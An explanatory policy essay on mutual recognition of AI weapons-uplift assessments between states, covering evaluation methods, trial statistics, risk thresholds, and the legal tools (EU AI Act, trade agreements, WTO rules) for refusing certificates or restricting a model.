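# Suspending recognition after a foreign-certified AI model is found to give weapons uplift

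## Recognizing another state's assessment of an AI model's weapons risk

Several governments run institutes that test whether advanced AI models would help someone make a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, or break into computer systems. Testing takes time, computing power, specialists and access to the model, and many countries are short of some or all of these. Such a country could let a model into its market because another country's institute has tested it and found no serious danger, much as governments already do with telecoms equipment.

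A foreign institute's finding about a model's weapons risk may prove wrong or become outdated after people have started using the model. The government that relied on the finding can then restrict the model, stop accepting the institute's results, or leave the agreement under which it accepted them. As of November 2026, these choices remain hypothetical for AI because no published agreement is known to oblige a state to accept another state's finding on weapons risk. Agreements on ordinary goods do oblige states to accept each other's findings, and they already contain most of the legal mechanisms an AI agreement would need.

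### Uplift, elicitation, safeguards and certificates

Uplift is how much a model adds to a person's ability to build a weapon or mount a cyberattack. A trained chemist gains almost none from a model that repeats a textbook she owns, but she may gain a good deal from one that can work out why her experiment keeps failing. A finding of uplift is therefore always relative to a kind of user and an alternative to the model, such as a search engine.

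Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples) and computing effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A team that tests a model once on a hacking exercise, in a chat window, might record a failure, while a team that gives the same model a command line and two hundred attempts might record a success. Both results would be accurate, so a low score alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out.

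Model safeguards are the refusals, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for forbidden content) and monitoring that stop users from reaching a capability the model has. A model that can write working attack code but refuses to do so still has that capability, and anyone who gets around the refusal gets the code. Two teams can therefore test the same model correctly and get opposite results if one tests with safeguards on and the other with safeguards off.

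A certificate is a formal finding that a named version of a model stays below a stated risk threshold. It might state, for example, that version 2.1 of a model, with its safeguards on, gives a biology graduate no significant help in making a listed toxin. Governments would first have to create such a document. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a preprint that proposes a machine-readable licence for AI systems, describes the output of today's AI audits as "reports, not licenses" and finds no AI counterpart to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate. The preprint is mostly about commercial audits that vendors pay for, so not all of its criticism applies to government institutes, but they too use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

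Under a mutual recognition agreement, states accept each other's assessment results without repeating the tests. Telecoms equipment is among the most common subjects. A laboratory in the exporting country tests a handset, which then goes on sale in the importing country without a second test. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) counted more than 130 such agreements worldwide in an OECD working paper, *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*. The laboratory tests to the importing country's rules, so that country keeps its own safety objectives and accepts only that a foreign laboratory is competent to test against them. A signed agreement may not work in practice. Two of the six sector annexes in the 1998 EU-US agreement were operating when the paper came out. If states used the same arrangement for AI, each would need its own risk threshold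 before it could accept another state's test against it.

### State A, State B and the finding of 1 August

In a hypothetical case, State A's institute tests a model and on 1 March certifies that the tested version stays below an agreed threshold for weapons uplift. State B has promised to accept A's results, so it admits the model without testing it. On 1 August, B's own institute tests the model for the first time and finds uplift above the threshold. Here, A is the certifying state, B is the relying state, and each institute is an assessment body, which trade agreements call a "conformity assessment body".

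On 1 August, B's officials cannot tell from the test result alone why it differs from A's March assessment. A's institute may have tested badly, or B's institute may have used elicitation methods that nobody had in March. The developer may also have altered the model since March, in which case the certificate describes a version that people no longer use. These explanations call for different responses.

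### Three things a state can recognize

B's options depend on what it recognized. The narrowest thing B can recognize is a single result, in this case A's certificate for this model. B undoes that recognition by refusing the result. The certificate of 1 March then stops counting in B, while every other certificate from A's institute counts as before. Refusal changes the model's legal standing, but people in B may still be able to use the model until B also imposes an emergency restriction, an immediate limit on that model in its territory.

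Under most mutual recognition agreements, B accepts that A's assessment institute is competent, puts it on a list, and must then accept the certificates it issues within the agreement's scope. The matching remedy is to suspend recognition of the institute, which temporarily ends that duty. Withdrawal removes the institute from the list.

Suspension affects models that have nothing wrong with them. A developer in A who expects a certificate for an unrelated model in September would have to find another recognized laboratory or ask B to run the tests. B could justify this burden if A's institute had skipped tests it had promised to run. The justification looks much weaker if the developer of the model that gave weapons uplift had changed it in June, after a sound assessment.

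A state can also recognize another state's whole system. B would then accept any model that is lawful in A, whatever B's own rules require. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two working examples of this for goods, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and both depend on unusually deep economic integration and some shared institutions. To end recognition, B must give notice and terminate the whole agreement or one of its sector annexes. B can also terminate an ordinary agreement on assessment bodies this way, but that ends recognition of every listed body at once, including any that B still trusts.

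The best-known proposal to judge AI oversight country by country is Trager, Kreps and Harack's, from 2023. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests an International AI Organization that would certify that a country's regulation of civilian AI meets international standards. The idea comes from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The abstract of the full report, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, specifies that the organization would certify states' jurisdictions rather than firms or AI projects. The scheme excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

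A country could fail certification because its rules are too lax or because it does not enforce them, and it would then lose trade. To hold its own certificate, each member would commit to banning imports of goods that integrate AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and perhaps also exports of AI inputs, such as specialized chips, to them. Trager and colleagues want this penalty to be heavy because the threat of exclusion would draw other states in, and they think a few major players could start the scheme.

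In the invented case, B's finding of 1 August would show that one certificate no longer holds. Under the proposal, the organization would have to decide whether A's whole system of oversight still meets the standard, and a single failed certificate is weak evidence on that question. If A lost its certification, B and every other member would have to exclude goods containing any AI from A, including sound models. Such a heavy penalty may deter careless regulation, but it is poorly suited to a dispute over one model. B would still need a quicker way to restrict that model while the organization deliberated.

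### What exists for AI in late 2026

Cooperation on testing is growing, and its main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in Seoul in 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance on best practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the guidance addresses outside evaluators and covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, making evaluations comparable, improving elicitation step by step, and keeping logs.

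Comparability matters most for recognition. If A's institute in March and B's institute in August used different scoring rules, or gave the model different amounts of computation per answer, their results could differ without contradicting each other, and B would have no fair ground for blaming A. Guidance of this kind helps two institutes find out whether they disagree, but it does not oblige either state to accept the other's findings.

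Secrecy limits what the network can do publicly. AISI reports that the Canadian institute has argued for maximum transparency about the intent and method of an evaluation, but with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators would withhold datasets on weapons and cyberattacks and what they know about defeating safeguards. Withholding this material is sound because it could help an attacker. But unless the two states' institutes also had a confidential channel, the relying state would have to trust a finding without seeing the evidence that best supports it.

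The bilateral agreements go no further than sharing information and coordinating work. Under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, cooperation "may include" exchanging information on evaluations and coordinating work on standards for them. Under a memorandum that Britain and Australia signed in June 2026, their institutes share insights and develop best practice for testing, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *UK and Australia pact on AI security risks* (2026).

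The UK-Canada partnership renewed in October 2026 comes closer to the language of trade law. In the text carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026), the two governments agree to collaborate on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". That recognition applies to security practices. The language on test results is weaker, referring to regular exchanges on evaluation methods and to "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The governments also plan to pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which might provide the confidential channel that open publication lacks.

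On 21 September 2026, a group of presidents and prime ministers used the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models to ask for mandatory testing before deployment, common standards, and work towards a United Nations institution that could set standards and enable verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported 22 endorsements, none from the United States, China, Britain or France, and noted that the call is not binding and creates no global testing regime.

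France then hosted the meeting that produced the Paris call of 9 November. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models that builds on the network's work, with particular attention to cyberattacks and to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in a shared public repository, but these would probably exclude the details that a relying state would most want to check in a weapons-uplift assessment.

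BetaKit lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, together with ten AI companies. The United States and China did not sign. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but are not on the list. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions, and Japan's prime minister stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. If those approaches lead to different risk thresholds, a model certified against one state's threshold will not have been tested against another's.

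Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides no legal basis for recognizing a foreign certificate on weapons uplift. It allows assessment bodies from a non-EU country to do the work of notified bodies, the certifiers that EU member states designate, if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. But notified bodies assess high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric systems. Weapons uplift falls under the duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are in a separate chapter. The European AI Office supervises those duties.

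Recognition of evaluation results between the AI Office and the British institute has so far been only an idea in a policy brief. In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) list "mutually recognise evaluation results" among possible joint activities. However, they recommend collaborating where sensitivity is minimal, and they say each institute should work alone on evaluations that need sensitive information or special model access. These criteria weigh against starting with weapons. They also note that the AI Office is a regulator that can investigate infringements, while the British institute is not. A state that bound itself to accept British findings would therefore give them more legal force than they have in Britain.

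Much of the supporting structure is missing too. In trade, accreditation bodies check that laboratories are competent and vouch for one another through international networks. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) identifies two of these networks, the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, as the infrastructure for mutual recognition, but argues that they must still be extended to AI. National capacity is also limited. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports an assessment of 24 countries led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference. Most of the countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organization but weaker in technical evaluation and verification, and fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting and sharing incidents. Many relying states might therefore have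 no institute able to make the finding that B's institute made on 1 August.

A binding duty to accept another state's assessment could still exist in an unpublished instrument. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because governments often regulate those fields through unpublished instruments, and outsiders cannot tell whether such an instrument exists. Weapons testing is close to those fields. On the public record, though, a real State B would have no duty to accept State A's certificate and could stop relying on it at any time, without notice, evidence or a hearing. Rules on notice, evidence and hearings come from agreements on medicines, equipment, aviation and software security, where states bound themselves and then had to settle how a partner could stop.

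## What counts as a finding of uplift

State B learned of the uplift from its own institute, but it could just as easily have learned of it from an independent researcher, the developer, the police after an attack, or an intelligence service. What B can fairly do next depends on what its source can prove.

A retest gives B the strongest evidence, because its institute chooses the method and records the model version, the prompts and the state of the safeguards. It shows what the model on sale in B can do on the day of the test. A researcher's report usually demonstrates that some prompt gets past the safeguards and produces a dangerous answer. If another team can repeat the result, B knows that users can get the answer, but not how much it would help them, since the same information may be available in a library.

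The developer often knows more than either, because it can test the model without safeguards and read its users' logs. B also has good reason to believe an admission that costs the developer money, but B can't count on getting one. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes limited visibility into how developers monitor, escalate and respond to biological risk findings before and after a model goes on sale.

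An attack is the most alarming evidence, but the weakest at showing uplift. Chat logs on a suspect's laptop would prove that he used the model and that its safeguards failed to stop him. They wouldn't prove uplift, because he might have carried out the attack without the model. Intelligence may show that a group is trying to use the model to develop a weapon, but B often couldn't share it with A or the developer. B could therefore use it more easily to justify a quick restriction at home than to support an accusation that A's institute has a right to answer.

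### Benchmarks, red teams and trials

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with scored answers. Institutes can run one quickly and repeat it on the same version of a model, but the score describes only the model, not the person using it. Old benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. In a RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks are no longer informative, while a set of harder ones still separates models and accounts for much of the recent gain. B should therefore investigate a jump on the hard tasks but give no weight to a high score on the easy ones.

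In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, value this method for finding failures and proving that a dangerous capability exists, but say it can't establish whether access to the model helps non-experts in general. Unlike a virologist, a novice may not know what to ask next or notice when an answer is wrong.

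Only a controlled trial compares people who have the model with similar people who lack it, but trials are the hardest evidence to get. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper that introduces a benchmark of refusals, calls trials too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests on the model itself. METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities, reports that setting up the large laboratory trial described below took four people more than a year. If B started a trial on 1 August, it couldn't have an answer in time for a dispute that autumn.

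Cyberattacks are easier to test than biological weapons, because an institute can let the model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 records that Britain's institute ran tests of this kind on the model. No institute can let volunteers finish a biological weapon, so a finding of biological uplift always rests on a substitute task.

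### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, everyone worked without instruction on five tasks that model the route from a known genetic sequence to a virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

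Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four people in the model group completed it (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The model group did better on more detailed measures. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a gap just short of statistical significance, and the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Because so few people had finished the sequence, the researchers added a post hoc analysis, in which they estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models slightly hindering novices or more than doubling their success.

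The trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a commentary from the organization that ran the trial, acknowledges that with a success rate of about 6 percent, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

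### How two sound trials reach opposite verdicts

Suppose that a model really does double novices' success, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people a trial needs in each group to notice:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.066 and p₂ is 0.132. Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, counting errors in both directions, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance, called its power, of detecting a real doubling. The square bracket comes to about 0.176 and the squared difference to 0.00436, so n is about 317, roughly four times the size of each group in the 2025 trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter false-alarm limit of 0.5 percent for novel causal claims, which would raise n to about 539.

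Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rates they observed, their trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If A's and B's institutes each ran a trial of that size on a model with that effect, both would detect it 13 percent of the time and both would miss it 41 percent of the time. The other 46 percent of the time, one institute would report uplift and the other would not, although neither had made a mistake. Even if each trial had 80 percent power, the institutes would disagree about one time in three.

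A trial that finds no significant difference is therefore poor support for a certificate unless it was large enough to detect one. B should ask for the interval around A's estimate as well as whether the result was significant. If the interval reaches 2.62, the trial has not ruled out an effect that many governments would call serious.

### What newer evidence adds

The models in the 2025 trial are more than a year old, and some of their failures may be out of date. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. In the DNA task, 60 people in the model group asked for materials, and the original coding counted 56 of those requests as correct. But only 29 people used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Bad advice therefore explains some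 of the failures that readers had blamed on clumsiness. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

The measured effect on computer-based tasks was already large. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87). That ratio makes the result look better than it was. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 17 percent, so most answers were still wrong. The study was also small, with 57 participants, of whom ten did the written and multiple-choice tasks. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat the novices using them. A benchmark score can therefore overstate what a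 novice will get out of a model, though the gap may close as people learn to use it.

Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran the largest of the newer trials. They had 527 non-experts write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, some with a pre-release model and some with a search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. The model counted as giving material uplift if it raised grades by a statistically significant amount and at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who planned with it from the start and for people who used it to improve an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met that test. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model stayed below the thresholds on a retest. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are expert guesses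 about feasibility.

A laboratory trial with 2026 models would help B most, but nobody seems to have published one. The developer Reflection says it has begun such trials. For now, B's institute would have to combine a jump in benchmark scores, red-team transcripts and perhaps a small planning study, and say openly how much each one shows.

### Different thresholds and false disputes

Two institutes can also disagree because they used different thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of weapon and use them with potentially catastrophic results. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic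 treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judges that it does not cross CB-2. If A had certified that model against a threshold like CB-2 and B's institute had tested it against one like CB-1, A would pass it and B would fail it even though they agreed on every fact about the model, and B's objection would be to the threshold it had accepted.

B also shouldn't take a developer's threshold label as a measured finding of uplift, because the label may be a precaution. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, so it applies the label conservatively. It also sometimes omits uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same CB-1 treatment.

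The definition of a threshold can also change. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a third-party record of company policies, Anthropic's CB-2 used to refer to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and now refers to replacing world-leading experts. Anthropic calls this a clarification. A certificate that cites "CB-2" without the date and the wording could refer to either definition.

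The same data can support both verdicts. Gupta and colleagues also asked the specialists how often the model's instruction reached expert level, and set the threshold for concern at 10 percent.

| Type of weapon | Expert-level instruction | Above the 10 percent bar | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | Yes | No |
| Biological | 19% | Yes | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | Yes |
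| Nuclear | 26% | Yes | No |

A state would act on all four rows if it restricts any model that gives expert-level instruction, but on only one if it asks whether people did better with the model than they would have with a search engine.

The choice of comparison matters just as much. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either Reflection's new model or Kimi K3, which anyone can already download, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. This is a sensible way to measure what the new release adds to the danger. But suppose novices succeed 10 percent of the time with a search engine, 20 percent with the older model and 21 percent with the new one. The new model then more than doubles the success rate compared with the search engine and adds only one percentage point compared with the older model.

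Uplift also depends on who is using the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Two institutes could therefore honestly report different amounts of uplift if one recruited philosophy students and the other recruited biology students.

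GovAI's October report finds that developers' biological evaluations are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, and it recommends a standard format for reporting uplift. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work.

A and B can avoid much of this by stating in the agreement, and repeating on each certificate, the type of user, the alternative to the model, the task, the state of the safeguards and the size of difference that counts. These terms may be hard to negotiate. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) recalls that in conventional arms talks China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A state with a strong AI industry could try the same with models.

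### When a restriction pays

B will nearly always have to decide whether to impose a restriction before the evidence is complete. Let p be the probability that the uplift is real, C the loss the restriction would cause, and H the harm it would avert if the uplift is real. Without the restriction, B can expect avoidable harm of p × H. The restriction is therefore worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C ÷ H.

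Say B is considering a sixty-day restriction that would cost its economy 10 million dollars. If the uplift is real, the model adds a 1 in 500 chance of an attack in those sixty days, and an attack would do 50 billion dollars of damage, so the expected damage is 100 million. The restriction would prevent only half of that, because some attackers would find another route, so H is 50 million. B should restrict the model if it thinks the uplift is at least 20 percent likely to be real.

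Suppose A's certificate led B's officials to start with a 10 percent probability that uplift is real. A researcher's report that is twice as likely to appear when uplift is real as when it isn't would raise that to 18 percent, just short of the line. A positive result from a trial with 36 percent power and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm would raise it to 44 percent, well over the line, though uplift would still be more likely absent than present. A negative result from the same trial would lower it only from 10 to 7 percent.

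One objection is that the rule breaks down when the assumed harm is very large. If the attack could start a pandemic costing 50 trillion dollars, with everything else unchanged, the line would fall from 20 percent to 0.02 percent. Almost any rumour would be enough to cross it, and a model that had just passed a trial would still be above it, since 7 percent is about 350 times the new line. B would have to restrict every capable model permanently, so certificates would be pointless.

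The weak step is the assumption that everything else stays the same. An attack a thousand times worse is probably much harder to carry out, and Hong and colleagues' volunteers mostly failed at a simplified version with the equipment provided. Nobody can measure the added chance of the pandemic, but if it is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 500, H falls to 25 million dollars and the line rises from 0.02 to 40 percent. H also includes only the harm that this restriction would avert, so if people can download another model that gives the same help, H is close to zero, however terrible the weapon.

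The estimated loss from suspending recognition is too low as well. A state that acts on a suspicion of 0.02 percent has to do so every time, so it would lose nearly all advanced models, including those its own scientists use for vaccines and network defence. After false alarms, researchers and partner institutes would also learn to keep their doubts to themselves.

The objection is still partly right. When the possible harm is great and the restriction is short and imposes little burden, B is right to act on evidence that would never convince a court. But B should set a minimum standard of evidence that doesn't depend on guesses about catastrophe. The evidence should concern a named version of the model and be specific enough for another team to check. B should also fix its estimates of harm before a case arises and apply them to its own developers' models. Otherwise it could justify any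 restriction by assuming a large enough disaster.

### How much proof, and of what

Checkable evidence that puts the probability of uplift above C ÷ H is enough to justify a restriction that B can lift, even if uplift is less likely than not. In the example, that threshold was one in five. B shouldn't wait for statistical significance either, because a trial of the usual size would miss a real effect more often than it found one. Lewis mentions the mistaken American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show weapons work there. Unlike the bombing, a mistaken restriction can be undone in an afternoon, although the developer may not get all its customers back.

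The standard of evidence should rise as the restriction goes on because B has had more time to run tests, even though the restriction's burden and the harm it averts may grow at about the same rate. If B has run no tests after sixty days, or the results were negative, the suspicion that justified the first restriction is a poor reason for a second.

A judgment on A's institute needs more proof, and of a different claim, because B would have to show that the institute did its work badly in March. The uplift found in August is weak evidence of that. A competent institute running a trial with 36 percent power would miss a doubling of the odds 64 percent of the time. Suppose a careless one would miss it 95 percent of the time. If B's officials initially put the chance of carelessness at 10 percent, learning that A's institute had missed the effect should raise their estimate only to about 14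 percent.

B therefore needs evidence about the institute's conduct, such as a promised test that A's institute never ran, a report on the wrong version, or missing logs. Before suspending recognition, B should show that a failing is at least more likely than not, the standard civil courts commonly use, because suspension burdens developers whose models have no known fault. Withdrawal is harder to reverse and does more lasting damage to the institute's reputation, so B should first have clear proof of a serious failing and give the institute a chance to respond.

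## Emergency restrictions on the model

Once B's regulator has enough evidence to act, its quickest option is to restrict the model itself, which it can do while still trusting A's institute. Suppose a laboratory passes a phone in March, and in August phones of that type start catching fire because the battery fails after 500 charges. The importing country can order the phone off the shelves the same day and still trust the laboratory, which may have run every required test, none of which involved charging a battery 500 times.

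Recognition agreements for goods let a government act against a dangerous product without proving anything about the laboratory that certified it. The same approach could work for AI, although a model can be much harder to withdraw from the market than a phone.

### Acting first and explaining within fifteen days

Article 15(2) of the European Community and United States' 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* lets a regulator take "all appropriate and immediate measures" if it finds that a product may endanger the health or safety of people in its territory, or may not meet a legal requirement that the agreement covers. The regulator can withdraw the product from sale, keep it off the market, recall it or ban imports. It then has fifteen days to tell its counterpart and the other government what it has done and why.

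The regulator can restrict the model without the other side's consent or a vote in the joint committee. It only has to find that the model may do harm, which suits a case like B's, where proof could take a year. Suspending the laboratory takes longer because the complaining side must first challenge the laboratory's competence in writing and let it respond.

The wording would need some changes for AI. A cyberattack on a bank may not endanger anyone's health, and a weapon built with a model's help may be used in a third country. B could still act on the second ground, failure to meet a legal requirement, but only if its own law sets a threshold for uplift. An AI agreement should therefore name national security and cyberattacks as grounds for acting.

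Article 15(2) also sets no end date for emergency restrictions, so a regulator could keep a foreign rival's product out for years, citing safety. The other government could ask for consultations and, if those failed, give notice to end the agreement, but that is a drastic response to a ban on one product. A and B would do better to agree that every emergency restriction lapses after sixty days unless the regulator renews it on new evidence.

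### Refusing one certificate and looking for oneself

The medicines annex to the same agreement has two narrower tools. Under the annex's current version, which dates from the EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017*, each side inspects the medicine factories in its own territory, and the other side accepts the resulting documents, meaning that it relies on their factual findings.

Article 8(2) lets a regulator decline a single document in specific circumstances, such as material inconsistencies or inadequacies in an inspection report, quality defects found after the medicine has gone on sale, or other specific evidence of serious concern about quality or consumer safety. The regulator must give its reasons to the other government and to the authority that issued the document. It may also ask that authority for clarification, which normally includes input from a member of the inspection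 team. The authority's other documents remain valid.

B should choose its ground for refusal carefully, because only one of those examples criticizes the inspectors. If B refuses the certificate of 1 March because A's report is inadequate, it is accusing A's institute of poor work, whereas refusing it because a test on 1 August found uplift makes a claim only about the model. B can still criticize the report later if it finds evidence against it.

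Article 18 allows a regulator to carry out its own inspection of a factory in the other side's territory. The regulator must give written notice first, and the local authority may join the inspection. The annex treats such visits as an exception to normal practice. B's institute can already test the version sold in B from its own offices, but it would need a provision like Article 18 for tests that depend on the developer's help, such as running the model without safeguards on servers in A. If A's staff joined those tests, they would see the prompts and answers themselves, and the two institutes would have less to dispute afterwards.

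### Urgency under WTO rules

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) also have duties under its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, as noted in the preamble to the 1998 agreement. The WTO agreement governs technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about product characteristics. A government normally has to notify other members of a proposed regulation that could significantly affect trade and give them reasonable time to comment. The WTO committee that oversees the agreement recommends at least sixty days.

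Article 2.10 lets a government skip those steps when urgent problems of safety, health, environmental protection or national security "arise or threaten to arise". It must notify other members as soon as it adopts the regulation, explain the urgent problem, supply copies on request, and take members' written comments into account. Article 5.7 makes a similar exception for testing procedures. B would need that exception if it suddenly required every model to pass a second test.

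Urgency exempts B only from the waiting time. Under Articles 2.1 and 2.2, B still can't treat A's products less favourably than similar products of its own, or restrict trade more than it needs to for a legitimate aim such as national security. If a model made in B gives the same help with toxins, B has to restrict both. If sending chemistry questions to an older model would remove the danger, B would struggle to defend a complete ban.

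These rules may not apply to an AI model. The agreement covers goods, while a chatbot running on servers abroad looks more like a service, and services have their own WTO treaty. A ban on one named model may also fall outside the definition of a technical regulation, which must lay down product characteristics. In the 2001 asbestos dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body remarked that a bare prohibition on asbestos fibres might not have met that definition. B could send the notice anyway, since it takes little effort, but A and B should write an urgency rule into their own agreement rather than depend on the WTO rule.

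### The European Commission's powers over models

The agreements above set out governments' obligations to each other. B also needs a power under its own law to give the developer orders, and the EU's AI Act provides one for general-purpose models. The Act's rules bind any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, including providers established outside the EU, according to European Commission guidance.

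The process normally starts with an evaluation. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, a page in its online guide to the Act, the AI Office may test a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and for access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which is useful in weapons tests because the prompts themselves may be secret.

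After that, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows a request to mitigate a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", while a request to restrict or recall the model need only be necessary and appropriate. A provider that ignores either request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

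When the matter is urgent, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens a formal case, including keeping a model off the market. It needs a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning evidence that would be enough if nobody rebutted it. This power has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

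The infringement requirement could cause problems in a case like B's. A developer that assessed its model honestly may have broken no rule when somebody discovers a new way to get dangerous help from it. The Commission could argue that leaving a known systemic risk in place is itself an infringement, but on the first day the developer has barely had time to address it. Without an infringement, the Commission would have to use the ordinary request, which does not require one.

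The developer has a right to be heard, though not always before the authority acts. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* extends the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance law to model providers. Under that law, a firm normally has at least ten working days to comment before the authority imposes a measure. In urgent cases the authority can act at once, but it must then hear the firm as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

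The Commission can take any of these steps without finding fault with a foreign institute, because its orders go to the provider. But B, unlike the EU, has promised to accept another state's findings. It therefore needs a power over the developer like the Commission's, and a clause like Article 15(2) so that using the power doesn't break its agreement with A.

### State B from 1 August to 1 October

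Suppose A and B copied these clauses into their agreement, and the uplift concerns a toxin on the agreed list. On 1 August, B's regulator checks that its institute tested the version on sale and that the evidence is good enough to justify a short restriction. That evening, the regulator alerts A's institute and the developer. The medicines annex requires each side to keep an alert system so that the other side learns of a defect in time to add controls or stop distribution. An early warning also helps B because the developer, unlike B, can change the model everywhere.

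On 2 August, the developer still hasn't offered a fix. The regulator orders it to send B users' questions about toxins to an older model for sixty days, and to cut off all access in B if it can't show within two days that the diversion works. B also writes to A that it no longer accepts the 1 March certificate for this version, gives its own test as the reason, and asks which prompts A's institute used. If B has decided to notify the WTO, it sends the notice now, since urgent notices are due immediately.

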